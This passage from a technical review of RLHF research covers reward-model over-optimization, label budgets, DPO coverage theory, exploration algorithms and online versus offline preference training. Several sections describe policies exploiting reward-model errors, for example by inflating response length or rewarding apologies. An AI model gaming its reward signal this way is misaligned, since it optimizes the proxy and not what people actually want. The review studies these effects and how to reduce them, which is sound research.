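where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is short. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of them suit the prompt. The best of n independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. That is 3.7 for a thousand draws and 5.3 for a million.

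If the gain is proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of labels, extra labels appear to add little. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 labels raises the gain by about 4%. The formula also suggests that ten times as many labels justify about 2.3 more units of divergence. Moving the policy less than this leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while moving it further risks over-optimization.

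To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter simulated labeller and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the labels were noisy, log M fit slightly better than √(log M). The experiment therefore strongly supports steeply diminishing returns, but gives weaker support for the exact formula.

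There are several reasons not to apply the 4% directly to a label budget. The theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a label on one response carries no information about a response that nobody compared. Real reward models generalise to such responses, which is the main reason for training them. The theory also assumes that the team chooses its pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so it does not cover labels collected in response to the policy's mistakes. In the experiment, every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, and the curve measures the value of more prompts as much as that of more labels.

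### Whether more rounds of labelling cure it

If the trouble comes from responses that nobody has labelled, the obvious remedy is to label them and train again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each step, the final gold score increases by

b · d · log k

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the second round adds as much as the third and fourth together. The damage from ordinary noise remains. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same from round toround, so every new reward model must be as good as the first. A team that divides a fixed budget into k small batches can't assume this unless it reuses the earlier labels.

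In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected preferences from a simulated labeller over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the labeller compared them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and policy. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the labeller had 7 billion. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

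Over-optimization shrank from round to round but had not disappeared after the fourth in any configuration. For most methods, the gains faded after three rounds. Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far worked much better than using only the latest batch or a fixed-size sample from every batch. Restarting the policy from its supervised version in each round was also safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

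These results support collecting labels in rounds, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from fresher labels. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model was trained on about four times as many labels as in the first. The first round also fell below the 2,000 comparisons that reward models needed in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so some of the improvement may come from having enough data. A fairer test would keep the total number of labels equal by comparing four rounds of 1,000 labels with 4,000 labels on responses from the original policy.

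Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the reward model can make its errors worse. The policy determines which responses the next reward model learns from, but ordinary training ignores this effect. If the policy concentrates on responses that the reward model overrates, the new data can strengthen the error instead of correcting it. In their small-scale tests, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. They propose a penalty on the policy's influence over later reward models, and report that it prevented the collapse in simulations and in a language model with about one billion parameters. Their proofs assume that reward-model training always finds a single best solution, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network.

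### Coverage and the needs of DPO

Theorists describe the gap between labelled data and policy by how many times more often the trained policy writes a response than the data source did. For response C with β = 0.5, this ratio is 66% to 2%, or 33. The reward model is wrong about C by 5 points, a squared error of 25. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, that error is only 0.5, which might pass unnoticed in a test on held-out labels. Averaged over the trained policy's responses, it is 16.6, or 33 times as much.

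Song and colleagues use such ratios to separate DPO from the standard procedure, in which a frozen reward model scores fresh responses. They prove that DPO needs "global coverage", an upper limit on the ratio for every response and every possible policy. In the three-response example, the limit is 50, set by a policy that writes nothing but C. The standard procedure needs only "local coverage", a limit for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. In both cases, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

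coverage limit × √(average squared error of the rewards on the reference policy's responses)

The local limit is never larger than the global one, so the guarantee for the standard procedure is never worse and can be much better.

The difference arises because DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the responses in each labelled pair. With β = 0.5, the ideal policy for the labels on A and B writes B 7.4 times as often as A. A policy that writes A 12% of the time and B 88% has the same DPO loss on these labels as one that writes A 4%, B 30% and C 66%, because both match this ratio.

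Song and colleagues' proof uses a similar case, in which the reference policy gives the third response a probability of zero and DPO's implicit rewards for the first two are slightly too low. If both rewards are low by 0.05 and β is 0.5, the probabilities of the first two responses add up to only 90.5%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third. Because of that zero, the KL divergence is infinite, and so is the shortfall, even though the rewards on the labelled responses were almost perfect.

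The standard procedure calculates its penalty on the policy's own outputs, so it detects this kind of drift. If the reward model's scores never exceed R in absolute value, the policy's divergence can't exceed 2R/β. But the penalty doesn't correct a wrong score. The policy that generated C 66% of the time was the exact optimum of the standard procedure with the penalty included.

The theorem implies that poor coverage greatly increases the number of labels needed. If the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, offsetting a doubled coverage limit takes four times as many labels. The theorem also suggests that a team planning to use DPO on stored pairs should spread its labels over a wider range of responses than a team planning to sample new responses. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) similarly concludes that labels help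 both by improving the reward model's fit and by bringing its data closer to the policy's output, but it derives no rule for dividing a label budget between the two.

Real language models satisfy global coverage only technically, because they give every token some probability, which makes the limit finite. But a 200-token response in which each token has a probability of one half has a total probability of about 1 in 10^60, and a limit of 10^60 is too large to give a useful guarantee. Local coverage isn't automatic either. Song and colleagues point out that a policy with a small average divergence from the reference policy can still write particular responses exponentially more often than the reference policy did. Their theorem assumes that this ratio stays moderate.

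They also tested a remedy that needs no new labels. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty calculated on fresh, unlabelled responses. On Reddit summaries, it performed better than DPO for both sizes of model:

| Model | Method | Win rate (GPT-4 as judge) | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
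| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These are averages over three runs. The lower divergence matches the theory's prediction, and the higher win rate suggests that some of DPO's drift was harmful. PPO still had a higher win rate than HyPO. It is less certain whether coverage explains the advantage of fresh responses in general, and Tang and colleagues tested this directly.

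### Caution when no more labels are coming

A team with no money for more labels can train its policy to avoid responses whose scores are uncertain. Pessimistic methods replace each score with a low estimate that is consistent with the labels. If response C's score is 3 ± 5, the low estimate is −2, and a policy trained on it with β = 0.5 reaches a true value of 0.88.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assumed that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that rewards are weighted sums of known features. According to Aouad and colleagues, they proved that the ordinary estimate of the reward converges to the truth, but that a policy trained on it can fail, while a policy trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data meet a coverage condition. Song and colleagues report that Zhan and colleagues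 (2023) showed that with explicit pessimism the data need to cover only the best policy. Song and colleagues suspect that a KL penalty alone can't achieve this.

An offline labelling budget should, in theory, be able to go to comparisons among good responses, without a search for every bad response that the policy might discover. In the example, labels on A and B are enough. The drawback is that a pessimistic policy can miss good responses that have no labels. If C had truly been worth 3, a policy with correct scores would have reached 2.28, while the pessimistic policy would have stayed at 0.88.

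The assumption that the team knows how uncertain each score is fails in practice. When the features are known, the uncertainty depends on how well the labelled pairs cover them. But a neural network learns its own features, and its scores have no reliable margin of error. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm does not require known features, but Song and colleagues describe it as computationally intractable. A common substitute is to train several reward models and use their lowest score. This works only if their scores for bad responses differ. If all the models have learned to reward apologies, even the lowest score will be too high. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, concluded that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it.

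### Exploration when labels keep coming

Online labels allow the opposite approach. If C looks promising, the policy can try it and a person can judge it. This wastes a label or two if C turns out to be bad, but it may find a good option that a pessimistic policy would have missed.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, argue that ordinary sampling is not enough to make such discoveries. In online DPO, the policy writes two responses, a person labels them, and the policy trains on all the labels so far. Nothing encourages it to write anything unusual. If the reference policy almost never writes the best response, the best response may never reach a labeller. Xie and colleagues prove that, even with only two possible responses, there are reference policies for which online DPO can remain well below the optimum until the number of labels reaches about

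½ · exp( 1 / (8β) )

That is about 134,000 labels with β = 0.01 but less than two with β = 0.1, so the theorem is a serious warning only for projects with a very weak penalty. Those are the projects meant to take the policy far beyond what the reference policy can do.

In each round, XPO takes one response from the current policy and another from the reference policy. It changes DPO's loss only by adding a small constant times the sum of log π(y|x) over the reference policy's responses. Because training minimizes the loss, this term lowers the probability of familiar responses and leaves more for unfamiliar ones. The ordinary DPO term corrects the policy when the labels show that an unfamiliar response was bad. Another research group used a similar term with the opposite sign to produce pessimism from offline labels.

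The guarantee for XPO doesn't depend on how well the reference policy covers good responses. It depends on "coverability", the coverage limit for the best possible source of data. In the three-response example, a source that wrote each response a third of the time would have a limit of 3, compared with 50 for the reference policy. The number of labels needed to come within ε of the best policy grows roughly as

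coverability × log(number of candidate policies) × exp(4R) / ε²

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. A poor starting policy no longer adds an exponential cost, as it can in online DPO.

The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a set of candidate policies that includes the ideal one, and a limit on how far any candidate's probabilities can differ from the reference policy's. Its least realistic assumption is that training finds the exact minimum of XPO's loss. The added term makes the loss non-convex, so training can stop at a suboptimal solution. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as β shrinks, which is when XPO's advantage over online DPO should be greatest. Modern language models also have billions of parameters, so the logarithm of the number of candidate policies is too large for the formula to give a realistic label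 count.

### When one response wins almost every time

The factor exp(4R) would be a problem even for an ideal learner. Raising the reward range from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of labels needed by about 55. Large ranges are common because, for questions with a single correct answer, the right response should beat a wrong one nearly every time.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the problem to the flat ends of the logistic curve. Suppose two good responses score 5 and 6 points more than a weak one. They beat the weak response 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, while the better one beats the other 73% of the time. Telling the two good responses apart therefore takes roughly 60 times as many comparisons if each is compared with the weak response than if they are compared directly.

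SE-POPO trains a policy against an opponent, a fixed source of the second response in each comparison. The first opponent is the reference policy. After a set number of labels, the trained policy becomes the new opponent, and this repeats about R times. Training against even a weak opponent produces a policy that is better by some constant amount, so each opponent is better than the last. SE-POPO also rewards exploration according to how often a response might beat the opponent, rather than how high its reward might be.

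With this design, the number of labels needed grows as R⁷/ε². Raising R from 5 to 10 multiplies that number by 128, whereas it multiplies exp(4R) by about 485 million. Xie and colleagues had described exponential growth as an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model, but Chen and colleagues proved that an algorithm can avoid it. Their main theorem assumes that the chance of winning is a weighted sum of known features. Real reward models have no fixed list of features, though an appendix relaxes this assumption. The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the learner's candidates and that the best policy is within a limited KL divergence of the reference policy. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues left out part of the exploration term because it was too slow to compute.

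The two theories differ on where the second response should come from. XPO takes it from the reference policy, and Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop exploration when β is small. Chen and colleagues reply that a policy that always beats the reference policy learns little from the comparison. In their test with DPO, the win rate over the original model after three rounds was 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the original model. They also report a large difference in average reward, but the two figures for the third round contradict their text and appear to have been swapped in the table.

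Chen and colleagues compared the full methods by training an 8-billion-parameter model for three rounds with a simulated labeller:

| Method | Win rate, familiar prompts | Win rate, new prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO in rounds | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% |

In the first two columns, the labeller from training also judged the results, while the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a different judge. Chen and colleagues consider the first two columns closer to real use, because developers usually want to satisfy the people whose preferences they train on. In those columns, the gain from deliberate exploration was about one percentage point. Both exploration methods also produced slightly longer responses than DPO, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the exploration term.

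## Stored or freshly sampled responses with the same labels

Exploration is useful only while a team is still collecting preference labels. Once it has spent its labelling budget, the team can train either on the stored pairs, as DPO does, or on fresh responses scored by a reward model trained on the same labels.

In most experiments, fresh responses work better than stored ones with the same labels, although there is a good theoretical argument that they shouldn't. The data processing inequality from information theory says that nothing computed from a dataset can contain more information about its source than the dataset does. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that training a reward model can therefore only lose information about people's preferences, and that sampling from the policy can't create any. They also prove that, under idealised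 assumptions including perfect optimisation, stored and fresh responses lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. This holds for any number of labels and any coverage. The advantage seen in experiments therefore has to come from how training uses the labels.

### Two policies trained from one set of labels

Tang and colleagues measured the advantage on four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors judge two chatbots' answers. For each dataset, they trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters to predict which of two responses would be preferred. They used this model as the simulated labeller and relabelled all the stored pairs with it.

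The researchers trained one policy with 770 million parameters directly on these pairs. For the other, they trained a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, on the same pairs and used it to pick the better response each time the policy generated two new ones. They never used the 11-billion-parameter labeller on new responses during training, so both policies depended on the same labels.

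Both also used the same loss, called IPO:

loss = (h − c)², where h = log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) )

DPO uses the same difference h, but its loss keeps falling as h grows. The IPO loss rises again once h passes the target c, which limits how much any one pair can change the policy.

To measure quality, the researchers used the 11-billion-parameter model to compare each policy's responses with those of a fixed policy that had trained online with the same model as its judge. They plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the starting policy so that neither method would look better simply because its policy had moved further by the time of the test.

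In both arms the win rate rose and then fell, the usual pattern of over-optimization. Fresh responses reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally gave a higher win rate at the same divergence. The difference in peaks was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Tuning is unlikely to explain the advantage of fresh responses, because the researchers tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths with stored responses but only one configuration with fresh ones. However, they did not match the amount of computation in the two arms, and they tested only on prompts from the training data.

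### The same responses in a different order

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because the policy writes a wider variety of responses than the dataset contains. They saved all 128,000 pairs from an online run (32 pairs a step for 4,000 steps), with the small preference model's labels. A new policy trained on this record in its original order repeats the online run, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. When they shuffled the record, the new policy did little better than one trained on the original dataset. It had trained on the same text as the online policy, so variety alone can't explain the online advantage. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where training on the shuffled record came close to the online run.

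Order probably matters because a pair is most useful when the policy might write the responses in it. A pair from late in the run compares two responses that the starting policy would almost never produce. If the policy is trained on this pair at the beginning, it can reduce its loss by changing the relative odds of those two responses, which hardly affects what it writes. The match can be approximate, since performance stayed the same with a little shuffling and dropped only when the order became much more random.

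Another possibility is that the stored responses were too poor. To test this, the researchers generated both responses in every pair with the final policy from the online run, whose responses were much better, and relabeled the pairs with the 11-billion-parameter model. A policy trained on this dataset improved only slightly on its starting point and stayed far below the policy that generated the data. Better responses and new labels did not make up for the mismatch between the data and what the policy being trained would write.

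Further variants support this reading. Pairing responses from step 800 of the online run with responses from step 4,000 gave a clear contrast in quality but did not help. Pairing responses from the starting policy with responses from step 800 worked much better, about as well as the original dataset. The original responses were already close to the starting policy because the researchers had first trained that policy to imitate them. Training on responses downloaded from unrelated models may therefore carry a larger disadvantage than the one in this experiment.

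### Choosing well and writing well

Tang and colleagues found that separate preference models were also better than policies trained on stored pairs at telling good responses from bad ones. The preference models classified 70% to 90% of training pairs correctly, while the policies peaked at about 70%. But among those policies, accuracy was almost unrelated to the quality of their writing. The policies trained on fresh responses wrote better, even though they classified slightly less than half of the stored pairs correctly.

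This is possible because IPO, like DPO, depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. If training makes the winner ten times less likely and the loser a hundred times less likely, the policy classifies the pair correctly, with h = 2.3, but generates the winner less often than before. In the experiments, the winners in the dataset became less likely over time, and the drop was steepest with stored responses. Fresh responses give more direct feedback because each comparison is between responses the policy is currently likely to generate.

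Even the policies trained on fresh responses were far from optimal. In theory, the optimal policy gives better responses higher probabilities relative to the reference policy, so these relative probabilities should rank its own responses by quality. None of the trained policies ranked their own responses significantly better than chance.

### A simpler loss and larger policies

Losses that contrast two responses cause the problem of falling probabilities. Tang and colleagues instead trained policies to imitate only the winner of each pair, a method they call best-of-2. They discuss results for three datasets. Fresh responses still did better than stored ones on two of them, but on Chatbot Arena stored responses did about as well, and slightly better at larger divergences.

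With this loss, the shuffled record worked as well as the online run, so variety seems to explain the advantage here. The order may have mattered less because imitation raises the winner's probability without relying on the policy's current odds between winner and loser.

The researchers also increased the policy from 770 million to 3 billion and then 11 billion parameters, keeping the small preference model. The advantage of fresh over stored responses shrank slowly. The advantage over the shuffled record shrank much faster on two of the three datasets, so data in the wrong order seems to harm larger policies less. On Chatbot Arena the results were unclear, and at 3 billion parameters fresh and stored responses performed similarly. Arena users ask about almost anything, but the study doesn't establish whether this or another property of the data caused these repeated exceptions.

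### How fresh the responses need to be

These policies were small even for 2024. Lanchantin and colleagues tested their intervals for updating the copy of the model that generates responses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The initial version generated all the responses for the offline run, so poor text from unrelated models can't explain any difference.

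For open-ended requests, they used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. The reward model was Athene-RM-8B, and DPO trained on the best and worst of several responses to each prompt. The table gives results on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, each with two AI judges. It also includes GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with the average for its prompt.

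| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, never updated | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every step | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every step | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

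Updating every five or ten steps gave most or all of the benefit of updating every step, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling does no harm. Updating less often also saves time, because many computers can generate responses in parallel while the weights stay fixed. Updating every 100 steps was too unstable on this task. One pass through the prompts took only 32 steps, so the policy would have gone through them about three times between updates.

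The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. On AlpacaEval, offline training gained 26 points with one judge and 7 with the other. Lanchantin and colleagues did not compare policies at equal KL divergence, and in some runs they updated the reference policy along with the copy that wrote responses. Updating the reference lets the trained policy move further from its starting point without a higher penalty, which may account for part of the advantage.

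The policies also exploited the reward model's preference for long answers, and responses grew longer in the runs with fresh text. The researchers corrected for length when choosing which checkpoint to test, and AlpacaEval makes a similar correction. The model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 47.4% to 35.0% after online training on open-ended requests alone, while training on both kinds of task raised it to 57.3%. The researchers did not run this test after offline training.

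In separate runs on mathematics alone, accuracy on the same test was 53.7% with offline DPO and between 57% and 59% with updates every 100 steps, every 10 steps or every step. A program checked each new answer against the known solution, so fresh responses added new information. These results therefore don't show what training with a frozen reward model could achieve.

### When online DPO becomes imitation

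Pan, Cai and colleagues (*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, 2025) analysed a version of online DPO in which the preferred response is fixed, for example because an expert wrote it, and only the rejected response is freshly sampled. They proved that this is almost the same as training the policy to imitate the preferred responses.

When β is small, DPO gives every pair nearly the same weight, about one half. If the losers are random samples from the current policy, their contributions average to zero, because probabilities must always add up to one: a change that makes some responses more likely makes others less likely by the same total. What remains is

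β/2 × (the gradient for imitating the winners), plus a small KL penalty

In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods performed almost identically. On one dataset, imitation raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 18.7, and this version of online DPO raised it to 19.0. On another, imitation scored 35.8 and online DPO scored 37.6.

The theorem does not cover ordinary online DPO, but similar algebra shows how online DPO differs. If the policy samples two responses at random, a small-β update mainly trains it to imitate the preferred one. The preferred responses get better as the policy improves, whereas a fixed set of expert responses does not. The policy can then improve only as far as the reward model can identify better responses.

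Pan and colleagues also found that the winners' quality mattered much more than the losers'. When they kept the losers at the lowest quality and raised the winners from low to best, AlpacaEval scores rose from 25.8 to 36.5. When they kept the best winners and varied the losers, scores stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. Replacing 10% of the data with pairs containing fresh losers raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the winners were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Replacing 20% gave no further gain.

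These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tang and colleagues, who failed to improve a policy with data from a much stronger one. The studies used different losses, sources of text and model sizes, any of which might explain the discrepancy. For a team with a fixed dataset, the safest conclusion is that good responses help if the policy can produce something like them.

### Cases where stored responses did better

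A policy that can't yet write good responses may have little to gain from comparing its own. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on either stored responses from a public dataset or responses that each model had written itself. An existing preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

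| Model | Before training | Stored responses | Own responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama-3, which had the best starting point, gained three times as much from its own responses as from stored ones. Zephyr, trained only by supervised fine-tuning, at first gained more than twice as much from stored responses. After that first round, it gained more from its own responses, which raised its score from 20.8 to 33.3, while a second round on stored responses raised it to 23.8.

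Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages, in which a model benefits first from diverse responses that show it what people prefer, and later from high-quality responses close to its own. Three models are not enough to establish a general rule, but the Zephyr result is a practical reason to start with stored pairs if the starting policy is weak. That result also resembles the Atari experiments in which recordings of human players helped more than extra labels.

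Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report a different failure in *CROCO*. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, using an outside reward model trained only on English preference data. For the offline run, the initial model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and they paired the highest-scoring response with one about two standard deviations below average. DPO on these stored pairs raised the average score on Danish tests from 65.0 to about 65.6. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and was less stable.

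They attribute this to a feedback loop in which the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors. With stored pairs, the reward model scores only text from the initial policy, so the policy cannot find new errors to exploit as it trains. This explanation is plausible, and Lanchantin and colleagues saw their policies exploit a preference for length. But the Danish comparison tracked only test results, not the reward model's scores, and the test results did not clearly fall; they only failed to improve.

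Another explanation is that the online run chose from only 16 responses per prompt, to save computation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 responses averages 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 only 1.8. The offline run therefore had better winners, which Pan and colleagues found to be the most important factor. Zhang and colleagues instead cite Pan and colleagues' theorem to support their own explanation, but the theorem assumes fixed winners, and Zhang and colleagues' policy wrote both responses. They describe the comparison, which covers one language and one online method, as "suggestive".

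The study's other results still favour training a model on its own text. When EuroLLM-9B trained on pairs written by a 3-billion-parameter model, it gained at most 1.7 points in any language and often nothing. When it trained on its own stored responses, it gained up to 3.6 points. The smaller model's weaker writing may explain part of the difference.

### If judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues suggest why training a reward model first could help even though it adds no information. In many tasks, recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only needs to learn whether a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. A limited set of labels may be enough to train the reward model but not the policy.

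DPO tries to learn to produce good responses directly from the labels, which is harder than learning to judge them. The standard RLHF procedure first learns a simple rule for judging responses, then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule. This excludes the many policies that fit the labels but aren't optimal for any simple rule. The advantage comes from searching fewer policies, so it doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality.

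The researchers tested the idea on Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained the reward models and the policies on the same labels, starting from the same supervised model. Online DPO trained the policy on the best and worst of 25 summaries that the policy generated for each post. Apart from the data, the settings were the same as in offline DPO.

The online version won more often, according to GPT-4o. The researchers also improved a policy that had finished offline DPO by training it on its own responses, without any new labels. A second pass over the stored pairs did not improve it as much. As the researchers reduced the number of labels, the online version kept a roughly constant lead of 10 to 12 percentage points.

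The separate reward models were more accurate than policies used as judges on held-out pairs, and better at picking the best of many new summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly easy.

If this explanation is right, fresh responses should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In one, the summaries were only two words long, and online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, the true reward was ROUGE-L, a version of the ROUGE score that also depends on word order. A perfect judge would have to know the human-written summary, so it could also write that summary. Online training gave no improvement on this task, although more offline training still helped slightly.

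Both results fit the prediction, but they also have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so stored pairs cover a much larger share of them. And a reward model that can't predict the human summary will score any new response inaccurately, regardless of why online training usually works. A cleaner test would vary the difficulty of judging while holding response length and reward model accuracy constant.

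### What the competing explanations predict

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh responses are more varied | Shuffling an online run should do no harm | False on most datasets with IPO, true with best-of-2 |
| Fresh responses keep the policy closer to the reference | Adding a penalty on fresh text to DPO should remove the gap | Song and colleagues narrowed the gap to PPO but did not remove it |
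| Extra examples make training easier | Adding more prompts should help | Almost no gain from nearly three times as many |
| Judging is easier than writing | The gap should disappear when both are equally hard | True in two tests, with other possible causes |
| The policy can't represent the ideal solution | The gap should shrink as policies grow | It shrank slowly up to 11 billion parameters |

Swamy and colleagues, who reported the result on extra prompts, also tested whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. They replaced the original summaries with a narrower set, all written by the starting model and labelled by GPT-4o. Online training still improved a policy that had finished offline DPO, so its advantage doesn't depend on training the reward model on text from many sources.

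The last explanation in the table has some theoretical support. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that online DPO can beat both offline DPO and the standard procedure when the reward model and the policy have equivalent limits and neither can represent its target exactly. They also construct a case in which the reward depends on only a few features and a separate reward model needs far fewer labels than DPO. This second result supports the idea that judging can be easier to learn. *Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a related pattern in models that imitate a stronger model, where offline training was enough when the student could represent the stronger model's behaviour.

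Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a different account, in which each round of training makes the policy's own responses more informative. Their proof assumes that every new pair is labeled based on people's true preferences. So it explains why new labels might be worth collecting, but not why a policy can improve using a reward model trained on old ones.

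The explanations' predictions differ most for long tasks. Swamy and colleagues expect fresh responses to have a larger advantage in long conversations and planning tasks, where writing a good response becomes harder much faster than judging one. If the main cause is instead a policy too small to represent the ideal solution, a larger policy should reduce the advantage on these tasks too.

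## Labelling during training and choosing which pairs to label

Training on fresh responses makes better use of old labels, but a frozen reward model is not updated with people's judgments of those responses. A team that still has money for labels can collect these judgments, but it has to decide when to collect them and which pairs to label. Asghari and colleagues varied both the timing and the choice of pairs. Fewer than 20,000 labels on carefully chosen pairs, collected during training, matched the results of 200,000 offline labels. A month later, *Random Is Hard to Beat* reported that selecting pairs deliberately gave no consistent gain over picking them at random. The two studies selected very different kinds of pairs, which explains much of the conflict between their results.

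### Four schedules for the same labels

Asghari and colleagues started every run from the same supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and each prompt received one label, which limited a run to 200,000 labels. They compared four schedules, including the offline one. The periodic schedule retrains the language model and the reward model from scratch after every 25,600 labels. The online schedule adjusts the existing models slightly after every 64 labels. The fourth schedule is the same as the online one, except that it uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which pair the labeller sees.

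The offline baseline had some protection against over-optimization because the researchers saved the policy every 160 batches and kept the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts.

At 20,000 labels, the periodic schedule is still identical to the offline one because it has not reached its first update. The main result therefore can't show whether a few short rounds would have done nearly as well as continuous labelling.

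### What happens after each batch

In the online schedule, one cycle has four steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The labeller compares two of the 16 for each prompt, and the reward model takes one training step on the 64 answers.
3. The policy trains on the labelled pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores.
4. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 more prompts and trains on the highest-scoring against the lowest and the second-highest against the second-lowest. This step needs no labels.

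Each pair enters the policy's training twice, once in each order. For a response y paired with y′, the update is

( P(y beats y′) − ½ + ε ) × gradient of log π(y|x) − β × gradient of the KL penalty

P is the reward model's predicted probability that y beats y′. Suppose P is 0.73. Without ε, the update raises the probability of y with a weight of 0.23 and lowers that of y′ with the same weight. The small positive constant ε, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, makes the upward push stronger than the downward one. If ε = 0.05, the weights become +0.28 and −0.18.

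The KL penalty differs from the usual one because it measures distance from a moving average of the policy's recent weights. It limits how fast the policy changes more than how far the policy can eventually move.

Without the nudge, performance eventually collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the policy avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge helps. One possible reason is that the policy picks each token from only its five most likely candidates, so the nudge shifts probability towards those five and away from everything else. That may keep the text coherent while the reward signal changes it. If the policy sampled from its full distribution, the nudge would average to zero, like the random losers in Pan and colleagues' proof.

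Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, as DPO does. This improved somewhat on the offline schedule but was not competitive with their online method, which uses a separate reward model.

### Finding the most disputed pair

Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. To choose which pair to label, the researchers need to know where the reward model is unsure, which a single score doesn't measure. To estimate this uncertainty, they attach 100 pairs of small networks to one shared reward model, adding less than 5% to its size. Training 100 separate models of 9 billion parameters would be far too expensive.

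Each member of the ensemble has two networks, one fixed at its random starting weights and one trained on the labels. The member scores a response by adding both networks' outputs to the main reward model's score. On text similar to the labelled responses, the trained network can learn to cancel the random network's output, so the members agree. On unfamiliar text, the random outputs remain, so the members' scores differ more.

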